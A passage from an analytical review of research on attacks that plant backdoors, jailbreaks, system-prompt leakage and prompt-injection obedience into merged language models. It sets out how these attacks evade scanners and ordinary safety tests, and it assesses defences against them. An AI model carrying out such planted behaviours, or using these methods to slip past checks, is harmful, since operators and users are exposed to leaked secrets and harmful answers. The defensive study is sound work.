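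Adding more models to the merge weakened the attack but didn't stop it. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers over all prompts fell from 88% in the smallest merge to 63.8% in the merge with five ordinary tasks. Raising the benign models' coefficients from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5 had less effect, lowering the rate from 69.8% to 65.8%. The same change lowered the web-address backdoor's success rate by almost 14 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends on a few precise activations, whereas harmful compliance is a broad shift in behaviour that tolerates more interference.

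That experiment kept the safety model's coefficient fixed, so the tests do not show whether raising it would help. A victim who noticed the harmful answers would probably try that first.

Ordinary utility scores would not reveal the problem either. Under Task Arithmetic, the attacked merge averaged 128% of the base model's performance on the four ordinary tasks, and the clean merge averaged 123%. Neither figure includes a test of refusals. WildGuard's verdict also does not show whether a harmful answer is accurate enough to be useful.

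### Payloads without a trigger

By default, RogueMerge's jailbreaking attack has no trigger, so the merged model complies with harmful requests from anyone. The merged models that leak their instructions or obey injected ones also do so for anyone. These attacks are therefore not strictly backdoors, and a victim who tried some harmful requests on the jailbroken model would find the same high compliance rate that the attacker exploits.

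Zhang and colleagues also built versions whose planted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains the trigger "GoodMagic". With the trigger present, about 66% of answers were harmful, compared with 69.8% for the version that needs no trigger. The rate of leaked instructions was about 82%, up from 78%, and the score on slipped-in tasks was 49% for both versions. When prompts lacked the trigger, all three rates were within 3.5 percentage points of those for the clean merge, so ordinary safety tests would probably miss the attack.

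A single malicious model can also carry more than one attack. One model combined the web-address backdoor, which had a 99.5% success rate, with the jailbreaking attack that needs no trigger, which had a 65.7% success rate. The merged model built from it had the same average utility as the one built from a model with only the jailbreaking attack.

### Merges that lose safety without an attacker

Merging can weaken safety training even when none of the merged models is malicious. In Zhang and colleagues' clean merges, the rate of harmful answers to out-of-domain prompts ranged from 18.3% under Task Arithmetic to 36.3% under TIES. This 18-point difference between merge methods is larger than the 13 points that plain fine-tuning on harmful examples added. The heavy trimming in TIES may remove much of what the safety model learned. The paper does not give the safety model's own rate on these prompts,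 so readers cannot tell how much of its safety was lost in merging.

Another study, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), which examined jailbreaks that transfer to merged models, found no loss of safety. It tested all ten pairings of five task-specific models. Without a jailbreak, the merges complied with almost none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The clean merges of Zhang and colleagues were similarly safe on plain requests, complying with 1% to 3%, so the two results agree where they overlap.

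It probably also matters which models in the merge were safety-trained. Safety training already in the base model, as in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, enters the merge at full strength, whereas merging dilutes safety training that only one constituent has, just as it dilutes a planted change.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this dilution directly by merging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back towards their base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell until they settled near the base model's level of roughly 43% to 60%. Merging changed the models' behaviour but had little effect on their knowledge. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly moved and stayed between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

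The same study argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since anybody can already download the base model and the merge is at least as safe. This argument partly applies to RogueMerge too, because a person who wants harmful answers can get them without planting an attack in somebody else's merge. But it covers only what a determined user could obtain. An operator who merges in a malicious model ends up with a product that gives harmful answers to its own users. A malicious constituent can also make the merge less safe than the base model, which merging with the base model itself would not be expected to do.

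A yes-or-no judge may miss some of the safety loss that merging causes by accident. *AlignMerge* (2025), which proposes a safety-preserving merge method, compared ordinary merges with a safety-tuned model on harmful and ambiguous prompts. It found a small set of failures in which the merged model's answers stayed below the toxicity threshold for refusal but differed from the safety-tuned model's answers on finer measures. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* lists preserving safety guardrails during merging as an open challenge for medical models.

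That survey also notes that subtracting the task vector of safety training from a safety-tuned model can make it unsafe again. RogueMerge might work the same way, by adding a change that opposes the safety model's task vector. The near-zero average cosine between its jailbreaking vector and benign task vectors does not rule this out, because an average over several tasks could hide one strongly negative value. Measuring the angle between the jailbreaking vector and the safety model's task vector would show whether the attack cancels safety training or works around it.

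Some 2026 work, including *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, studies harmful behaviour that appears only after merging.

### Leaked system prompts

Companies that build products on a language model usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. These instructions can contain business rules or other details the company wants to keep private. In the extraction attack, a user asks the merged model to repeat everything it has received. The malicious fine-tuned model makes the merged model more likely to comply.

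Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on system prompts that users had shared publicly. They tested it on 100 other prompts from the same source and 200 from two different collections. Some of those 200 include explicit instructions not to reveal the prompt. The wording of the extraction requests also differed between training and testing. Across six merge methods on Llama-3-8B, clean merges leaked 6% to 11% of the system prompts, while attacked merges leaked 64% to 83.5%. The attack worked about as well on the two new collections as on the source used for training.

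On Qwen-2.5-7B, the attacked merge had a leak rate of 100% in-domain and 99.5% out-of-domain. The clean merge's rates were 25% and 20%, already higher than those of its Llama counterpart. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's explicit markers around the system prompt make the prompt easier to extract.

These results are further evidence against the idea that small errors over many tokens are what defeats attacks on merged models. To copy a system prompt of 100 tokens without a mistake 78% of the time, a model has to get each token right with a probability of about

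$$0.78^{1/100}\approx 0.998$$

The merged models leaked text from their prompts even when the attacker had never seen that text. Copying is probably easier than reciting from memory, because the model only has to repeat what is in the prompt. Clean merges also leak text occasionally, which confirms that language models can do this without any attack. The malicious model mainly has to get the merged model to start copying.

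Exact matching makes the reported leak rates conservative. A reply that paraphrased the system prompt or left out one line would not count as a leak, although it might reveal everything the company wanted to hide. The true leak rates of clean merges are probably higher too, for the same reason.

With five attempts per system prompt, the attacked merges leaked 87% to 93.5% of the prompts, and the clean merges leaked 20% to 31.5%. Under Task Arithmetic, the in-domain rise over the clean merge was 66 points, about the same as the 69 points for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 78% chance of success, five attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The observed rates are lower, so some system prompts are hard to extract even with repeated requests, though the paper does not report what they have in common.

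Retries also make the older attacks more serious. LoBAM leaked about 40% of system prompts with one attempt and 60% to 79% with five.

### Slipped-in instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The instruction tells the model to abandon its task and do a different one. Zhang and colleagues trained the malicious constituent model to obey such instructions, then tested the merged model with injected tasks from several datasets.

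The gains were small. Under Task Arithmetic, the score on injected tasks rose from 33% to 53% in-domain and from 34% to 47% out-of-domain. RogueMerge also had little advantage over the older attacks, which averaged 39% to 44%. The paper says that RogueMerge had the highest success rate in every setting, but under DELLA it scored 45% on in-domain injections, while Merge Hijacking scored 46%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the small gains by the way they measured success. The score counts whether the model completes the injected task correctly, so a weak model can obey the injection and still fail. If $a$ is the probability that the model switches to the injected task and $q$ the probability that it then completes the task correctly, the score is roughly

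$$r=a\,q$$

The attacked merge scored 37.1% on ordinary instruction-following, 61.5% on mathematics and 45.2% on multilingual questions, an average of about 48%. If the injected tasks were equally hard and came from these areas in equal numbers, a model that always obeyed the injections would also score about 48% on them. The attacked merges scored 47% and 53% on the injected tasks, so they may already have obeyed nearly every injection.

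The same estimate suggests that the clean merge obeyed roughly three injections in four without any attack, since it scored 33% to 34% on injected tasks and its ordinary scores average about 45%. The attack therefore had little room to raise that rate. Recording whether the model switched tasks, regardless of the quality of its answer, would measure the attack more directly.

Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with the higher scores of the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B, which reached 57% in-domain and 56.5% out-of-domain under attack. But greater ability raised the score with and without the attack, and hardly changed how much the attack added. The clean Qwen merge scored 34% and 43.5%, so the attack added 23 points in-domain and 13 out-of-domain, compared with 20 and 13 for Llama-3-8B.

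### Private data from another constituent

A model can also leak text that it memorised during training. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack to extract personal data, such as a named person's contact details, that another model in the merge has memorised but refuses to reveal. The attacker fine-tunes a malicious model to answer any request for personal data, then submits the model for merging. After the merge, the attacker asks the merged model for the information.

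The malicious model does not need to know the data. It learns to open its reply in the affirmative, and the merged model then tends to continue with the content that was asked for, because it generates each token from the text so far. If $o$ is the affirmative opening, $d$ the private data and $x$ the request, the probability of a leak that begins this way is

$$P(o,d\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\;P(d\mid x,o)$$

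The malicious model raises the first factor. The second depends mostly on what the other model memorised. Merging dilutes that model's task vector too, which could make the data the attacker wants harder to recover. But Lu and colleagues report that the attack recovered personal data character by character, with several language models and merge methods.

Zhang and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because it relies on standard fine-tuning, which had failed for their own payloads. That reason is not conclusive, because standard fine-tuning failed completely only for the web address. It did raise the rate of harmful answers to out-of-domain prompts, and an affirmative opening is more like a harmful answer than a web address is. Running both attacks on the same memorised data would show whether training against simulated merges makes a difference.

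*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a similar attack, PhiMM, with more modest results. The attacker publishes a model that appears to have a useful speciality but has learned to respond to certain instructions by recalling relevant private information and then stating it. After merging, leaks of personal data increased by 3.9% on average. Leakage through membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular text was in the training data, increased by 17.4%.

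Both figures compare the merged model with the situation before merging, so they combine the malicious model's effect with that of merging itself, which might make a model more or less likely to reveal its training data. Comparison with a merge without the malicious model would separate the two effects. Both attacks also require the attacker to be able to query the merged model, so they threaten public services more than models that a company uses internally.

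### Refusals

A planted refusal would make the merged model refuse harmless questions that contain the trigger. An attacker could use this to disable a service for chosen inputs. Yuan and colleagues tried this once by adding a second malicious model to their standard merge. Its advertised task was QNLI, the question-and-answer matching task, its trigger was "NG" and its payload was "I can't answer this question."

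The preprint gives no usable success rate for this test, because the reported rates repeat utility scores from the table for fine-pruning, a defence. The two utility rows in the refusal table also match the fine-pruning table, even though the refusal test merged an extra model. The whole refusal table therefore looks like a copy, and it cannot support the claim that two malicious models with different payloads both work in one merge.

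Yuan and colleagues found that longer payloads lowered the ASR, which suggests that a full sentence would have a lower ASR than the single word "merging". However, safety-tuned models already produce refusals, so a safety-tuned constituent might reinforce a payload of refusals even though it works against a payload of harmful answers.

A good test would judge refusals by their meaning, since a model that declines with different wording has still failed the user. It would also need the clean merge's refusal rate on the same harmless prompts, because that rate may be well above zero. The safety-tuned model in *AlignMerge*, for instance, sometimes refused to discuss protests or security training at all.

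## Defences tested against these attacks

Someone who merges models can defend against a malicious constituent model at three points: before the merge, on the merged weights, and while people use the merged model. For language models, most of the evidence on these defences comes from the two groups that built the attacks. Yuan and colleagues tested three defences against Merge Hijacking, and Zhang and colleagues tested more against RogueMerge, both with Task Arithmetic as the merge method. Researchers who want to show that an attack is dangerous have little reason to tune a defence until it works, so a defence that failed in these tests might do better if someone else tuned it.

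### Changing a constituent before the merge

Zhang and colleagues modified the malicious model in four ways before merging it. Norm clipping limits the length of a task vector. In its standard form, which comes from federated learning (many parties training one shared model), it replaces a task vector $\tau$ with

$$\tau'=\tau\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{T}{\|\tau\|}\right)$$

so a vector longer than the threshold $T$ shrinks to length $T$ and keeps its direction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean instruction-following data. Distillation trains it to imitate another model, here Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which never learned the planted behaviour. Pruning removes the weights that contribute most to the attack, which the defender locates with the help of attack examples.

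The table gives the ASR over all attack prompts, followed by the merged model's average utility as a percentage of the base model's. The ASRs in the first row combine the in-domain and out-of-domain rates of the clean merge.

| | Web address | Harmful answers | Leaked instructions | Slipped-in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean merge | 0% / 123 | 14.5% / 123 | 7% / 123 | 33.7% / 123 |
| RogueMerge, no defence | 99.3% / 132 | 69.8% / 128 | 78% / 129 | 49% / 133 |
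| Clipping, $T=1.5$ | 80% / 130 | 46.5% / 117 | 67.7% / 126 | 45.3% / 128 |
| Clipping, $T=1.0$ | 40.5% / 123 | 40.3% / 115 | 68.3% / 126 | 44% / 128 |
| Clipping, $T=0.5$ | 0% / 112 | 29.5% / 114 | 66% / 112 | 36.7% / 121 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.3% / 132 | 58.3% / 128 | 77.3% / 128 | 49% / 134 |
| Distillation | 59.8% / 130 | 65.5% / 126 | 74% / 128 | 45% / 135 |

Clipping seems to weaken the attack with injected instructions, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it leaves this attack largely unaffected. The attack raised the score about 15 points above the clean merge's without clipping, but only 3 points at the tightest threshold, where utility was 2 points below the clean merge's. Part of the fall in the score may come from a weaker model failing at the injected tasks, because the score counts only correct answers. Clipping also reduced the rise in harmful answers from 55 points to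 15. Only the attack that leaks instructions kept most of its effect, with 59 of 71 points remaining.

They also call the loss of utility from clipping prohibitive, partly because they measure it from the attacked merge's score of 132. Without the attack, the victim would have a clean merge, which scores 123. The middle threshold cut the web-address backdoor to 40.5% with no loss of utility relative to the clean merge. The tightest threshold removed the backdoor completely but kept only 12 of the 23 points that merging gains over the base model, which scores 100 by definition. The paper gives no figures for a clean merge with the same clipping, which would show how much of the loss comes from clipping alone.

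### What clipping implies about the size of the attack

Zhang and colleagues say RogueMerge resists different merge methods because it encodes the malicious behaviour in directions rather than magnitudes. When they discuss clipping, they claim only that the attacks with leaked and slipped-in instructions "do not rely on large magnitudes". Clipping tests both claims quite directly because it changes a vector's length but not its direction.

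The broader claim fails for the web address, because the backdoor went from 99.3% to 0% with its direction intact. It therefore also needs a certain size. If the threshold applied to the length of the whole vector, that vector must have been longer than 1.5, because clipping at 1.5 already weakened the attack. Clipping at 0.5 would then have left less than a third of its length. With a merge coefficient of 0.3, this would be equivalent to merging the unclipped vector with a coefficient below 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found the attack effective at coefficients between 0.25 and 0.4, and they consider 0.1 too low for a constituent model to contribute its skill. The backdoor evidently survives the scaling down that victims normally apply, but fails when the vector is scaled down much further.

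An attack could require a vector of a certain length without that length being unusual among the benign vectors. Zhang and colleagues do not report the lengths, so their experiments do not show whether a size check would single out the malicious constituent. Their narrower claim best fits the leaked instructions, which had an ASR of 66% at the tightest threshold, but it does not fit the slipped-in instructions, where most of the attack's effect disappeared.

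### Retraining and pruning

Fine-tuning on clean data helped only against harmful answers, and more epochs brought no further improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful compliance and instruction-following depend on neighbouring parameters, so training one disturbs the other. A simpler explanation for the weak results elsewhere is that the malicious model had already learned to follow instructions, so more of the same data would change it little. Training it to refuse harmful requests would be a more direct defence against harmful answers.

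Distillation worked better than clipping against the web address payload. At the same utility of 130, distillation reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 59.8%, while clipping left it at 80%. Distillation had little effect on the other three payloads.

Pruning reduced leaked instructions from 78% to 37.3%, harmful answers from 69.8% to 63% and the score on slipped-in instructions from 49% to 45%, with almost no loss of utility. Leaked instructions fell by more than half, although Zhang and colleagues describe these reductions as slight. The method requires examples of the attack, so the defender has to know what kind of behaviour to look for. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on the web-address backdoor.

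The researchers tested each treatment separately, and a combination might achieve more. They acknowledge that their evaluation of mitigations was limited. Existing defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt extraction deal with malicious prompts, so the researchers had to adapt other methods to repair malicious weights.

### Inspecting a constituent before the merge

A victim could try to identify the malicious model instead of treating every model. Zhang and colleagues first compared weights by averaging the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each constituent's task vector and the others in the merge. The jailbreaking constituent had an average of 0.963, within the benign range of 0.963 to 0.980. Grouping the vectors into malicious and benign gave a silhouette score of 0.02, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

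This result is unsurprising, because task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles whether or not one of them is malicious. Cosine distance also ignores length, so it would not detect the enlarged vector that a LoBAM attacker publishes. A more sensitive test might compare a suspect model with several trusted models for the same task. Pawlak and colleagues measured average cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 between image models fine-tuned for the same task, which provides a baseline for identifying an unusual vector. These papers include no such test on language models.

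Scanners look for the backdoor itself. BAIT uses a model's output probabilities to reconstruct texts that might be a planted payload, then scores each candidate. It gave the planted web address a score of 0.38, far below its detection threshold of 0.85. A second tool, GenLLMGuard, tries to recover the trigger, but the trigger was not among its top 20 candidates. Even if BAIT had worked, it would cover only part of the problem, because it searches for a fixed text and harmful answers vary in wording.

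The most direct way to inspect a model is to send it attack prompts and count how often it misbehaves. This detects payloads without a trigger, but versions of the attacks with a trigger passed this screening.

### Repairing the merged model

Yuan and colleagues tested one repair on a merged language model, a version of fine-pruning. They fine-tuned the merged model on 100 clean examples from each of its three tasks and then pruned 20% of every layer. The attack success rate stayed at 100% after each step. Utility on MRPC, the sentence-comparison task, fell from 74.4% to 71.6%, and the other two tasks changed by less than a point.

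Yuan and colleagues attribute the result to the way they thin and enlarge the backdoor vector, but they did not test fine-pruning on a backdoor made without those steps. The fine-tuning used only 300 clean examples and no triggered ones, so it had little chance of changing the response to the trigger. The table also gives the other two tasks the same utility score as each other at both stages (84.2%, then 85.4%), so a copying error is possible.

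Researchers have developed more specialised repairs on image models. Pawlak and colleagues proposed Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS) in 2025. The defender plants a backdoor of their own, such as a white square that switches the label, calculates its backdoor vector $b_{\square}$ and subtracts a multiple of it from the merged model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{merged}}-\mu\,b_{\square}$$

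The method assumes that different backdoors change the weights in partly similar ways, so removing a known one weakens an unknown one. In merges of ten models for the same task, it lowered BadMerging's ASR from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet100 and from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR100. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Against the same group's stronger attack, which combines several backdoor vectors, the ASR stayed at 94.7% or more. With a different fixed trigger, it fell to 89.2% on CIFAR100.

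Zhu and colleagues followed in 2026 with Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). They first use the merged model and 10,000 ordinary photographs to learn a pattern that activates suspicious features while leaving the subject of each picture recognisable. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. They then train an extra model to classify the altered pictures correctly and mix its task vector into the merge:

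$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}}+\alpha\,\tau_{\text{extra}}$$

The training covers a range of values of $\alpha$, so the repair does not depend on one exact mixture. LFPM avoids building a new model for each value by mixing the two models' internal features. BadMerging's attack mixes features in a similar way.

Zhu and colleagues compared LFPM with IBVS and three general defences: SAU, which trains on adversarial examples, and SAM and PAM, which make a model less sensitive to changes in its weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on car images, followed by the average accuracy over six tasks. In the last column, the attacker knows about LFPM and adapts to it.

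| Defence | BadMerging | LoBAM | Adapted BadMerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% / 63.6% | 86.1% / 58.4% | 100.0% / 62.7% |
| IBVS | 64.2% / 42.9% | 8.6% / 38.8% | 80.1% / 44.0% |
| SAU | 63.0% / 47.0% | 7.3% / 49.2% | 99.2% / 54.9% |
| SAM | 10.0% / 40.6% | 3.2% / 53.7% | 32.3% / 41.1% |
| PAM | 4.4% / 46.7% | 3.1% / 52.2% | 18.1% / 49.1% |
| LFPM | 0.5% / 58.7% | 3.8% / 54.5% | 2.4% / 57.1% |

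LFPM clearly outperforms SAM and PAM against BadMerging, but they do about as well as LFPM against LoBAM. In the BadMerging tests, LFPM reduced accuracy by an average of 5 points. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by no more than 3 points on each of the other tasks. The photographs used for the repair probably contain little that resembles satellite images or traffic signs. A victim could check this by adding such images to the repair data.

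IBVS lowered accuracy by about 20 points in tests by Zhu and colleagues, but by less than half a point in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues used a different merge, which combined six tasks, and may also have subtracted a larger multiple of the vector. They were testing a rival to their own method, so their result calls for the same caution as the reruns of older attacks.

IBVS and LFPM have results only on CLIP-like image models. They may not transfer to language models, because they were designed for attacks with optimised triggers. A defence that searches for existing weaknesses in a model might miss an arbitrary trigger word.

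Other merge-specific work also concerns images, including the 2024 safety-aware subspace method for classifiers and DiffSafeMerge for diffusion models. Pawlak and colleagues mention two approaches that apply to language models. Arora and colleagues proposed averaging, which removes ordinary backdoors, and a 2024 method by Chen, Sun and colleagues uses conflicts between task vectors to neutralise a backdoor. Both approaches came before Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge, so their original results cannot show whether they stop either attack.

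### Filtering inputs and outputs

The remaining defences leave the weights alone. Yuan and colleagues tested paraphrasing, in which another model (GPT-3.5-turbo) rewrites each input before the merged model sees it, in the hope that the trigger gets lost. They also tested CLEANGEN, which checks each token as the merged model writes it. CLEANGEN compares the probability of a token under the merged model with its probability under a separate reference model:

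$$s=\frac{P_{\text{merged}}(\text{token})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

If $s$ exceeds a threshold, set here to 20, the reference model's choice replaces the token. Yuan and colleagues tested this defence on the usual fixed payload, "merging", and on a second payload, in which the trigger makes the model give the wrong label. The table shows the ASR, followed by the utility.

| Defence and payload | MRPC | QNLI | Hate speech |
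|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed word | 100% / 74.4% | 100% / 84.6% | 100% / 84.8% |
| Paraphrasing, fixed word | 39.4% / 74.0% | 38.4% / 83.2% | 45.0% / 82.8% |
| CLEANGEN, fixed word | 0% / 65.2% | 0% / 59.4% | 0% / 56.8% |
| None, wrong label | 95.8% / 74.4% | 96.4% / 84.4% | 95.8% / 84.2% |
| CLEANGEN, wrong label | 72.4% / 69.8% | 70.0% / 66.8% | 71.4% / 61.0% |

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy only slightly but required an additional model call for every input. The ASR was still around 40%, presumably because the rewriting model sometimes kept the odd word "MG" as if it were a name. An attacker who can query the service repeatedly would have better odds, since five attempts would succeed at least once in 92% of cases if each had an independent 40% chance of success. If the merged model complies with harmful requests from everyone, there is also no trigger for paraphrasing to remove.

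CLEANGEN's two results follow from its formula. A clean reference model almost never answers a classification question with "merging", so the ratio is very large and CLEANGEN replaces the word. A wrong label is a more plausible answer, and because the merged model's probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio passes 20 only if the reference model gives that label a probability below 5%. If the reference model is unsure of the answer, CLEANGEN will therefore leave the wrong label in place.

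The remaining ASR of about 70% overstates how well the second attack still works under CLEANGEN. With this defence, the merged model got 30% to 39% of ordinary inputs wrong, and a wrong answer to a triggered input presumably counts as a success for the attacker. Subtracting these errors leaves an effect of 32 to 42 points, roughly half the 70 to 81 points without the defence.

CLEANGEN severely reduced utility, lowering scores to 56.8% on hate speech and 59.4% on QNLI. Both tasks are two-way choices, so guessing would score about 50% if the labels were balanced. Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model to sort news articles, so it often replaced correct answers with poor ones. A better reference model should lower the scores less, but someone who already had a trusted model that was good at all three tasks would not need the merge.

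Zhang and colleagues did not test filters on prompts and replies, arguing that these address the later misuse and not the malicious weights. That distinction matters little to someone running a merged model. WildGuard, the model that judged the harmful answers in their experiments, can also serve as such a filter. If it blocked every reply it classified as harmful, the rate of harmful replies it measured would drop to zero by definition. The true rate would depend on how many harmful replies WildGuard misses. The filter would also make the merged model less useful to the extent that it blocked harmless replies.

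### Checks for people who merge third-party models

Someone who merges strangers' models can make four checks, in the order below. Only the last has direct support from the RogueMerge tests. The other three are inferred from how the attacks work, and none of these papers measures how well those three perform.

The first defence is to check a constituent's provenance, including who published it, which base model and data they used, and whether it is itself a merge of other people's models. Comparing the file's checksum with the publisher's can rule out a tampered copy, like the one in the 2023 Mithril Security demonstration, but not a dishonest publisher or an honest one who trained on poisoned data. A good benchmark score cannot replace these checks, because the malicious RogueMerge constituents scored 221% to 234% of the base model's performance on their advertised task, and a clean one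 scored 226%.

The victim can next check the length of the task vector against those of models that had the same base and the same kind of fine-tuning. The kind of fine-tuning matters because full fine-tuning moves the weights much further than LoRA does, so an enlarged LoRA change could look small beside a fully fine-tuned model. An extreme length is a reason to exclude a model or ask its publisher for an explanation. An ordinary length rules out only crude enlargement, because most of the vector may come from honest training. Clipping every vector as a precaution has the drawbacks that Zhang and colleagues measured.

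The third check is to rebuild the merge several times, leaving out a different constituent each time, and run all the versions on the same prompts. Merging requires no training, so most of the work is in the testing. Under Task Arithmetic, RogueMerge raised harmful answers by 55 points over the clean merge. With 50 prompts for each version, chance would typically shift such a difference by about 8 points, so even a small test could identify the responsible model. A single malicious constituent is present in every version except one, so the victim should look for the version that differs from the rest and not trust the majority. The comparison can miss the culprit if two constituents carry the same attack. It also cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test prompts.

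Finally, the victim should test the merged model for safety, even if every constituent passed such tests separately. The tests should include plain harmful requests, user-written jailbreaks, requests to repeat a system prompt, and instructions hidden in other text. Ordinary benchmarks cannot replace these tests, because RogueMerge did not lower benchmark scores. A poor safety result does not prove an attack, because merging alone can weaken safety training. The versions from the third check can then show whether one constituent caused the poor result. A good result makes a broad, triggerless attack unlikely for the kinds of prompt tested, but it cannot rule out behaviour triggered by a word that the tests did not include.
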